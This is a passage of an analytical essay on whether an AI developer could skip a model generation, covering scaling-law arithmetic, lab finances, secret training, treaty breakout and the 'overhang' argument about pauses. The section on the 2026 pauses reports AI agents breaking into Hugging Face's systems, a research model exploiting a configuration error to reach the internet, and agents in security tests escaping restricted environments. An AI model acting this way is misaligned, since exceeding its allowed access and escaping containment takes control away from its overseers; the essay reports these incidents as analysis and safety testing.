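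Researchers disagree about how common this problem is. Some think many techniques that help small models do little for large ones, and vice versa. Others cite studies that compare old and new training methods at several scales, which they read as showing that the newer methods usually work better at every scale. If they are right, small runs are a good way to choose between methods. But the developer still needs a capable model to test methods that depend on the model's abilities.

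The GPT-4 case also doesn't show that small runs are enough by themselves. OpenAI had both the small runs and GPT-3.5.

### Can a checkpoint replace the missing model?

In one sense, no developer can skip a generation, because any run that reaches 10²⁸ operations must first pass 10²⁷. The developer could stop there, take a checkpoint and study it as if it were the intermediate model.

The checkpoint wouldn't be quite as good as a model designed for 10²⁷ operations, because it would have too many parameters for the amount of text it had been trained on. In a common scaling law, the loss is roughly c + A/N^0.3 + B/D^0.3, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and c, A and B are constants. The best design for a given amount of compute makes the last two terms equal. With ten times the compute, the best N and D are each about 3.2 times as large. A tenth of the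 way through the large run, the model has 3.2 times as many parameters as the skipped model would have had, but has been trained on only 0.32 times as much text.

The large model's parameter term is 0.71 times the missing model's, and its text term is 1.41 times the missing model's, so the sum of the two is about 6% higher. Under this formula, the large model catches up after about 13.5% of its training, or five weeks into a run of nearly nine months. Developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of a run, which improves the model, so an unfinished checkpoint looks worse than the formula implies. Engineers can correct for that by copying the checkpoint and giving the copy a short final phase of training. They also have to post-train the copy before they can see what it can do.

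A developer that does all this gets much of what the intermediate model would have provided. It can measure the checkpoint's abilities, use it to write training data and decide whether to continue. But it gets this information after it has assembled the chips and fixed the model's size, so a bad design choice is expensive to undo. Leaving all 1.6 million chips idle while it studies the checkpoint costs about $77 million a day, so a 26-day pause costs as much as the intermediate run would have. The developer could put the chips to other work or continue training during the tests, but if it continues training, the checkpoint will soon be out of date.

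### Large runs that disappointed

Small trial runs could have predicted GPT-4.5's loss perfectly, but they couldn't have shown that OpenAI would soon have a better use for the compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, very likely with less training compute. This was largely thanks to new reasoning methods, which researchers probably found while GPT-4.5 was in training or shortly before.

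Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still in training, and used it to help train the smaller Llama 4 models, but never released it. We can't tell from this whether the training went wrong, the design was poor or the model was too expensive to run for what it could do. But it shows that a developer can get some value out of a large model that customers never use.

Neither case shows that skipping a generation caused a run to fail. GPT-4.5 was a smaller step up from GPT-4 than the hundredfold step. But a developer that can misjudge a step of that size can presumably misjudge a larger one, and would lose more money on it.

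### Trials that nobody else sees

The commenter's question about a cheaper trial depends only on the developer wanting its own run to succeed, which is no reason to publish the result. Denain and Wu found that developers already train models they never release, so another unreleased model would not be unusual.

A three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations would have used less than 3% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The intermediate run would have used about a quarter of them, leaving enough to serve customers and continue much of the company's research. A developer could do both runs, learn most of what it needed to know, and then start the hundredfold run while the latest model the public had seen was still the 10²⁶-operation one.

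A developer that tests a model privately misses what it would learn from public users. OpenAI spent six months improving GPT-4's behavior with lessons from ChatGPT and from people it had asked to attack the model. A developer keeping its intermediate model secret could use its own employees and hire testers. OpenAI says it consulted more than 50 outside experts about GPT-4. But a few dozen testers won't find everything that millions of users would, and each tester is another person who knows the model exists.

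For most developers, then, training the intermediate model and keeping it private looks better than skipping it. The hundredfold model could surprise the public just as much either way, but a developer that trained the intermediate model would first see a model with a tenth of the compute and have the chance to stop.

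## Who would choose to wait, and why

A developer that trains an intermediate model but keeps it private still gives up the sales, publicity and feedback that a release would bring. The third premise is that some developer would accept this loss. The size of the loss depends mostly on who pays for the developer's chips.

### Companies that live on sales

Anthropic's finances show what a leading developer has at stake. They became public in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned share sale. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in that half-year, or 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.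 A year earlier, they had cost twice the company's revenue.

The intermediate model would cost about $2 billion to train. If Anthropic keeps 45 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for compute, it would need an extra $4.4 billion in revenue to recover that cost, or 27% of its revenue in that half-year. The amount needed is actually lower, since the compute bill also covers research. Anthropic's revenue had just grown fourteenfold in a year, so this isn't a demanding target, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

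Keeping the model private would also put existing sales at risk. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so they can presumably switch soon after a rival offers something better. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic has to pay for chips that it booked years in advance. The Indian Express cites a tally of up to $807 billion in agreements over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which the company expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

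Anthropic could afford to hold back one model while it went on selling older ones, but it couldn't go long without any sales. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in mid-2026. Together these would pay for the $20 billion hundredfold run more than six times over. With no sales, they would cover about three and a half years of the SpaceXAI contracts, or about 20 months of the full $807 billion if it were spread evenly over ten years.

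Investors want to see results too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek set out to raise about 50 billion yuan in 2026 and is close to raising at least 80 billion ($12 billion), because interest grew after it released its latest model, according to Nairametrics' *DeepSeek nears $12 billion funding as investors bet big on AI* (2026). OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March 2026 and by September was discussing at least $30 billion more. Investors can also change their minds quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. They were reacting to accounts rather than to a model, but the cut suggests that a company in this position cannot rely on steady support from investors.

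The largest technology companies depend less on AI revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising, so they could keep a model private for longer. But Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, and its shareholders will presumably want to see results. Cloud companies such as Amazon also have a reason to prefer frequent releases, because they rent out the chips that serve users. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

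A company can hold back even under this pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it had a reason to stress that cost because it was arguing for shared standards that would bind its rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down on its own. He describes its core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

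A company with that plan has a strong reason to train every generation, because each new model can speed up work on the next, but it has less reason to let anyone else use the models.

### Reasons to keep a model private

When a lab releases a model, rivals can test how good it is, infer something about the methods behind it, and decide whether to copy the approach. OpenAI treats even a summary of its progress as sensitive. When it published how its models' perplexity (a measure calculated from the loss) had improved over time, it said it was doing so "despite its competitive sensitivity".

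Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it many questions and train their own model on the answers. The original developer pays for the research and the large training run, and the rival gets some of the benefit for much less. Keeping the model private prevents this, but it protects the developer's lead only until somebody else releases a comparable model that rivals can distill instead.

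A developer might also hold back a new model because it lacks the chips to serve it. A model with ten times the training compute usually has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so it needs about 3.2 times as many operations to produce each word. If a developer uses half its fleet to serve its current model, serving the new one to the same users would take 160% of the fleet. The developer would have to charge more, ration access or wait for more chips. But withholding the new model doesn't free any chips, because users still need the old one. The developer could also use the large model to train a smaller, cheaper one for release, as Meta did with Behemoth.

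Safety has become another reason to wait. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* cited an Axios report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to release their newest models or keep them for internal use. Some wanted to stop developing them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed *training* a powerful model over security concerns.

Delaying training matters more to the argument about saved compute than delaying release does. If chips keep arriving while the developer waits, it can do a bigger run when it starts, and may decide that the model it had planned is no longer worth building. The other reasons for waiting apply to a model the developer has already trained. Skipping the training run saves only the $2 billion and a quarter of the fleet for three months. A commercial leader might still skip it if it expected a much better method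 soon. OpenAI would have had reason to skip GPT-4.5 if it had known how well reasoning methods would work.

### Safe Superintelligence

A company with no customers loses no sales by waiting. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune (2025) quotes the company's website as describing a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI has said it will release nothing until it develops superintelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

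Investors funded this plan anyway. SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch. In early 2025 it raised about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September. It had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to put their phones in a cage that blocks wireless signals. Later that year Gross left for Meta. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence*, Meta had tried to buy SSI and Sutskever refused.

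In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said SSI might release something before building superintelligence. He reasoned that superintelligence might take a long time to build, and that an earlier release would help the world get used to powerful AI and prepare for it, while SSI learned how safe and robust its system was in real use.

Both reasons are arguably weaker a year later. Rivals expect AGI within a few years, and the public can already see from their models what powerful AI can do. But SSI can't learn from rivals' releases how its own system behaves, especially if it works differently from theirs, so it still has reason to learn from users.

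It probably does work differently. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, recounts that in the same interview Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more data, parameters and compute would still improve models but would struggle to repeat the fundamental leaps of the previous decade, and that AI was returning to an age of research. So the founder of the best-known straight-shot company doesn't seem to believe that a large enough jump in compute would be sufficient by itself.

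Compute has nevertheless become central to SSI's plan. On July 27, 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which together would raise SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude". In a post quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said the increase would come within 12 months and that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling". The announcement still described SSI as a straight-shot lab.

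Nvidia invested after what the two companies called "rare access" to SSI's research. A developer can apparently raise billions of dollars by showing an investor enough evidence in private. But Nvidia isn't a typical investor, because it sells chips. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, estimates the investment at about $5 billion and says SSI will probably repay it by buying Nvidia's chips.

Reports of a first model followed almost immediately. In early August, Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release a model that month. On August 25, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the model. The next day, Globes reported that investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward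 a product, and relayed speculation that SSI's model could keep learning as it read.

August ended without a launch. In late October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* described SSI's funding and goals without mentioning a model, and no report of a launch had appeared by early December. Outsiders cannot tell whether Baker was wrong, SSI missed its date, or SSI has a model that it is showing only to a few people.

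### How far a tenfold increase takes a small company

SSI's planned increase is as large as a model generation with r at 10, but SSI started from a small base. If it spent $5 billion renting H100s at $2 an hour each, it could run about 285,000 of them for a year. OpenAI had six times as many at the end of 2025, and committed ten times as much money to compute for 2026. SSI has no users to serve, so it is fairer to count only OpenAI's research chips, which were about three times as many as SSI could rent.

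To match OpenAI's late-2025 fleet after a tenfold increase, SSI would have needed 170,000 H100s beforehand. Renting that many for a year costs about $3 billion. Singh, citing The Economist, puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. A year's rent would therefore have taken all the money SSI had raised before the Nvidia deal, so it almost certainly had fewer than 170,000 H100s.

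If SSI put all 2.5 billion chip-hours into one run, the run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, a quarter of the hundredfold run. Vera Rubin chips may provide more computing power per dollar, but SSI also has to pay for experiments and staff. SSI could make up the difference with a better method, and JNS reports that Sutskever has told associates he found a "different mountain to climb". If SSI's method were ten times as efficient as everyone else's, the run would count as 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations of effective compute, and nobody outside the company would have seen a predecessor. That jump would come more from the new method than from saved compute.

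Other new labs have even less. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", research companies founded within a two-year period, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Their average funding, about $800 million, would pay for a run of roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Their combined funding would pay for a single hundredfold run, with $3 billion left over.

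Some of them soon release products. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has launched a service for customizing models, and The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that it is discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has said that he and his cofounders at Discovery Loop may make decisions against the company's financial interest, though this will be easier to judge once they face such a decision. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* reports that the company is seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion, weeks after seeking it at about $10 billion.

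### What a government could do

A government could pay for the hundredfold run from taxes and never sell anything. At $20 billion, the run would cost roughly 2% of the annual US military budget. The US government has spent on this scale in secret before. During the Second World War, it spent about $2 billion developing the atomic bomb, which was a far larger share of the economy than $20 billion is today, and most of the people working on the bomb didn't know what their work was for.

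A government could also take chips from companies. The US Defense Production Act, for instance, already allows the president to make companies put defense contracts ahead of other customers. Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China. If those shares held for the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025, the United States had about 12 million and China 2.4 million. The hundredfold run needs 1.6 million for nearly nine months, which is about 13% of the US total or two-thirds of China's.

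With all 12 million, the US government could train a model with about 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations in the same time, 750 times as many as the 10²⁶-operation model. No company could match that by reallocating its own fleet, but it is still well short of the 10³⁰ operations needed to skip a generation of the size seen between earlier GPT models. Using all 12 million would also require linking many companies' sites and shutting down most of the country's AI services, which would be hard to hide.

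Governments can keep secrets in ways that companies can't. An employee who leaves an AI company can join a rival, or talk to a reporter and risk a lawsuit, but someone who reveals classified work can go to prison. However, most of the people who know how to do a training run this large work for a few companies, so a government would have to hire them, contract with their employers or take over the companies.

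OpenAI argues that countries increasingly see the most capable AI as vital to their security. That would give them a reason to run a secret project, but probably not to skip a generation. An army or intelligence agency would want to use the intermediate model, for example to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, and it could do so without announcing the model.

### Preparing to break an agreement

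The motive for waiting changes if governments agree to cap training runs at, say, 10²⁶ operations. A party that wanted to be able to break the agreement could do most of the preparation legally. It could buy chips to serve users, improve its algorithms in small experiments, and collect training data. Even a two-day rehearsal on 1.6 million H100s would be within the cap.

Only the large run would then break the rules. In nuclear arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The equivalent here is the length of the large run, which is nearly nine months with 1.6 million H100s and about three months with 4.6 million.

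One reason to skip the intermediate model applies to a party breaking the agreement but not to a company selling models. Training that model separately would also violate the cap, and it would take 26 days on 1.6 million H100s, giving inspectors that much longer to notice. The party could instead start the large run and examine a checkpoint a tenth of the way through, which would provide much of the same information with little or no delay.

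Preparations like these can be made in good faith. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A developer or government in that position might intend to comply and still want to be ready in case somebody else doesn't. Inspectors would have trouble telling such a developer or government apart from one that planned to cheat.

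### Who has both the motive and the compute

OpenAI is the only developer whose late-2025 fleet clearly approached the size the hundredfold run requires, though Anthropic and Google may now be near or past that size. All three have growing reasons to keep a model private, but none has much reason to skip training the intermediate model unless safety concerns or a pause delay it until they can train a bigger one. Google looks best placed to wait because it has its own chips and advertising income.

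SSI and some of the other new labs say they have a motive to wait, but they lack the compute. The US government could get the compute but currently has little reason to skip a model generation. An agreement that limited training would give both the US and China a reason, though China would have to commit most of its chips.

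## Pauses in training and the jump that might follow

A developer can also skip a generation unintentionally, if safety concerns or a government stop its large training runs while its computing fleet keeps growing. Opponents of a pause often warn of this, which they call the overhang argument. The argument doesn't depend on secrecy or on anyone giving up sales to prepare for a jump.

Suppose a law stops developers from training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chip makers keep improving their chips, and developers keep buying them to serve users. Then the law expires, and each developer trains the largest model its chips now allow. That model uses many times the training compute of its predecessor, and nobody has experience with the models that would normally have come between them.

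Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of this argument in 2023 to defend moving early. He reasoned that if AGI came sooner, it would have less spare compute to expand into, so AI would improve more gradually and people would have longer to adapt. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, used the argument against a proposed moratorium in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected hardware to keep improving during a pause and AI ability to jump when it ended. She also thought safety researchers learn mostly by working with models near the frontier, so they would get less done during a pause. If she is right, pausing while models are weak would leave less time later, when they are strong.

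### Catching up or starting again

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute would cause rapid progress later only if the limit ended suddenly or somebody evaded it, and if developers then got back to roughly where they would have been without it.

He compares two simple models of what happens when training resumes. Suppose the limit of 10²⁶ operations lasts two years, and the largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. If developers catch up with the old trend, their first run after the limit uses 25 times as much compute as the last one before it. If growth merely resumes at its old rate, they start again from 10²⁶ and stay two years behind the old trend.

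| Years since the limit began | No pause | Pause, then catch-up | Pause, then the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

With full catch-up, two years is long enough to skip the model with 10²⁷ operations, but even then the hundredfold jump would need a pause of 2.9 years.

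These figures leave out better algorithms. Under a cap, developers could keep using improved methods to train models with 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would rise ninefold during the pause, and everyone could see the results. Under a complete ban on training, nobody would see that gain until the ban ended. The first model afterward could then have as much as 225 times the effective compute of the last one, though algorithms would surely improve more slowly if nobody could train anything.

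Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between catch-up and the old rate, but says he doesn't know where. Breaking down the fivefold annual growth helps a little. Over two years, that growth would make training runs 25 times as large. At Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance improves 1.35 times a year, better chips would let the same money buy a run only 1.8 times as large. The remaining factor of almost 14 has to come from bigger budgets and longer runs. The overhang therefore depends less on improving hardware, the usual explanation, than on developers raising and spending far more money every year while the law stops them from building bigger models.

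Stein-Perlman concludes that full catch-up after a pause is even less realistic than it first seems, partly because a pause weakens several feedback loops. He points out that better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, speed up research and help generate training data. He also expects a training run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better.

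He asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of the same size in 2018. At a threefold improvement per year, algorithms became 81 times as efficient between then and 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. As a rough guess, a 2018 version would have been about as capable as a model trained with 1/81 of GPT-4's compute, which is close to what GPT-3 used. Compute can't make up for missing ideas very quickly. This would slow catch-up more after a total ban than after a cap on training runs, because developers under a cap could still look for ideas in small experiments.

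A commenter on the essay argued that a cap might even lead developers to fundamentally more efficient methods that also work at larger scales, because developers with ever more compute look for methods that make use of it. Stein-Perlman was doubtful, since developers already have every reason to look for such methods if they are within reach.

Whether a limit ends suddenly depends on politics. It might have an expiry date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country reveals a frightening new system. If a limit never ends and nobody can evade it, there will be no jump, however many chips accumulate.

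A cap also removes the leader's advantage, because rivals can catch up to 10²⁶ operations while the leader can't go beyond it. Several developers might then make the jump at about the same time. That could be more dangerous than a jump by one developer, but it would hardly be unannounced, since everyone would know when the cap ended.

### Looking for overhangs in history

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched for the same pattern in other technologies. He looked for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and where progress then returned quickly toward its old trend. He went through 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of different technologies, several hundred graphs in all, and found no good example.

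The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Heninger noted that few people spend much money on making cars go this fast. If the record had mattered more, someone would probably have put a jet engine in a car earlier.

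Two other graphs also showed pauses followed by rapid progress, but nothing external had held either technology back. Progress in fiber-optic cables paused because the next design needed three changes to work at once, and then it caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

Heninger also looked at Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved a great deal in those years, so alcohol could have become much cheaper as soon as the ban ended. He couldn't find data on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. He also pointed out that nuclear power became more expensive under stricter regulation, and that its supporters hope looser rules would bring back the costs of the 1960s. They don't expect costs to fall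 to the level they would have reached by now if the trend of the early 1960s had continued.

He suggested some reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and students from entering a field. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

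This evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest, because most of the technologies never had an external pause and so can't show what happens after one. Of the few that did, the land speed record partly caught up, and it is also the one whose crucial input had another large market. AI chips have another large market too, since developers need them to serve users.

Readers proposed the US Navy as a better example. A treaty negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s limited battleships until it lapsed in 1936. One commenter counted seven large aircraft carriers and one small one at the start of the Second World War. Counting each small carrier as 0.3 of a large one, he calculated that the fleet grew from 7.3 carriers to 61.2 by 1945, more than eightfold. Total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Aircraft had also improved enormously during the years when the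 navy built few ships.

Heninger looked up the tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The US data seemed to show an overhang, and perhaps the Italian data did too, but the data for the other great powers didn't. A naval history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the data, because they mixed warships with support ships and active ships with those in reserve, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Both also thought the growth had more to do with war than with the treaty, since a country at war spends more on its navy whether or not a treaty held it back before.

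That seems right, but not entirely reassuring. If a government ends a limit on AI training because of a military emergency, it may also pay for a far larger run than developers would have reached on the old trend. The jump would then come mostly from new spending, and the pause would have contributed only by preventing the models in between.

### Would a pause still help?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a reply to people who oppose pauses on these grounds, argues that a pause still delays the danger even if progress is faster afterward. That depends on how much compute dangerous AI needs. Suppose AGI takes 10²⁷ operations. Without a pause, developers reach that amount after 1.4 years. With a two-year pause and full catch-up, they reach it after two years, so the pause delays AGI by about seven months, though the first model after the pause has 2.5 times the compute that AGI requires.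 If AGI takes 10²⁸ operations, it arrives after 2.9 years either way, so the pause causes no delay and removes one of the models people could have learned from. With anything less than full catch-up, the pause delays AGI somewhat in both cases.

Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is for two years of progress to be spread over two years than to come all at once at the end. He thinks time is most valuable to safety researchers near the end, when they have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. So seven extra months at the start of a pause may be worth less than seven months with a model just short of AGI.

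The reply also argues that chip production may fall if developers can't use the chips for bigger training runs. This point was stronger when training and research dominated demand. About half of OpenAI's compute now goes to serving users, who would keep using AI under a cap. But demand would grow more slowly if models improved more slowly. If developers doubled their fleets each year instead of quadrupling them, they would have four times as many chips after two years rather than sixteen times as many. A run that used the same share of the fleet for the same time would be four times as large, less than one tenfold generation.

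The simplest remedy is to raise the limit in stages. After two years at 10²⁶ operations, a government could raise it to 5 × 10²⁶ and then by another factor of five every six months. Developers could be back on the old trend a year after the first increase, and no model would use more than five times as much compute as the one before. Developers would have to train and test each model quickly, because a large run takes at least three of the six months between increases. Stein-Perlman recommends a gradually rising limit, or safety tests for large training runs, over a limit that ends all at once.

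A government in a hurry might not follow a schedule like this. But the problem would then come from how the pause ends, which the people designing the pause can at least prepare for.

### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, this debate was hypothetical. Then OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training.

OpenAI was the first to pause training, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (the main form of post-training) on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying in August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller ones to check its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that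 the company had also moved resources to safety. The large run began on August 28.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. The company didn't announce this until October 23, when it said it had cut off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

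During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this.

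Anthropic has announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. It had planned to start pre-training its next model in November but has put this off until at least January 2027 to work on safety and security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted the delay.

| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
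|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some training under tighter security, and other research |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | At most about six weeks after the July incident | Smaller runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Security tests using AI agents |
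| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, and sales of existing models |

None of these pauses left a data center idle. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that after OpenAI tightened its rules on Astra in August, it gave Astra-class models about 59% less computing hardware the following week and other models about 17% more, which made up for most of the cut. If those two groups account for all the hardware, Astra-class models had been using between 22% and 37% of it, and total use fell by at most 11%. OpenAI said it was moving safety work to its new, more secure systems first, so some of the compute may have gone to making later models safer.

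UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research at Anthropic was continuing and would offset part of the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that Anthropic released two new models on November 9 and that nobody outside the company can check when pre-training was supposed to begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and was moving on to post-training as usual.

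Suppose the delay is exactly what Anthropic says it is. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, six weeks of growth adds 20% and eleven days adds 5%. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its training from the July shutdown to August 28 and again for the September pause, the total would be 50 days, or about 25%. By comparison, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is more than four times the low end. Building up a hundredfold overhang would take a pause 25 times as long as Anthropic's, with chip purchases continuing throughout.

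Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in a delay of that length, even though it is far too short to skip a generation.

The pause may not delay dangerous AI by much, however. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate a median delay of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, Anthropic recovers about 94% of the lost time because its research continues. That is close to the catch-up end of Stein-Perlman's range, at least for a short delay to one kind of training. The estimate doesn't show whether a developer could recover two lost years after also losing revenue, investors and the lessons of a whole model.

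### Proposals to slow down

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI's abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

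He proposes instead that companies be barred from using a significantly better model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days after developing it. Anthropic is trying this voluntarily with a 14-day wait. Lifland's model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it kept to the rule throughout.

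A waiting period of this kind carries little risk of an overhang, because the company still trains every generation of model. It can sell each model, and safety researchers can study it during the wait.

OpenAI proposes thresholds of ability that developers may cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. It would measure ability partly by perplexity, and the first requirement would be that people can still monitor the models. Such thresholds could create an overhang if a developer spent two years below one while its computing fleet grew, then passed several in a single training run. But a developer can measure perplexity at checkpoints during the run, so it could be required to stop at each threshold. OpenAI also wants the limits to change as confidence in safety methods grows, which would raise them in stages.

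Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. The overhang argument matters most for a long pause like this. After a five-year pause on training, full catch-up would mean a 3,125-fold increase in compute, though fleets could hardly keep growing fast enough to allow it. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. That pace would depend on China, and a government that had just concluded its rival was racing ahead would have little patience for raising the limit in stages.

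## How large a jump in ability extra compute buys

The fourth premise is that ability would jump far enough to take a model from well short of AGI to AGI. Even a developer with the chips, the engineers and a motive to skip a generation will have wasted $20 billion if the new model is only a little better than the old one.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss fell smoothly as training compute grew, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. If the loss that training can remove follows this rule, ten times the compute reduces it to 89% of its original value, a hundred times to 79%, and 10,000 times to 63%. Halving it takes about a million times the compute.

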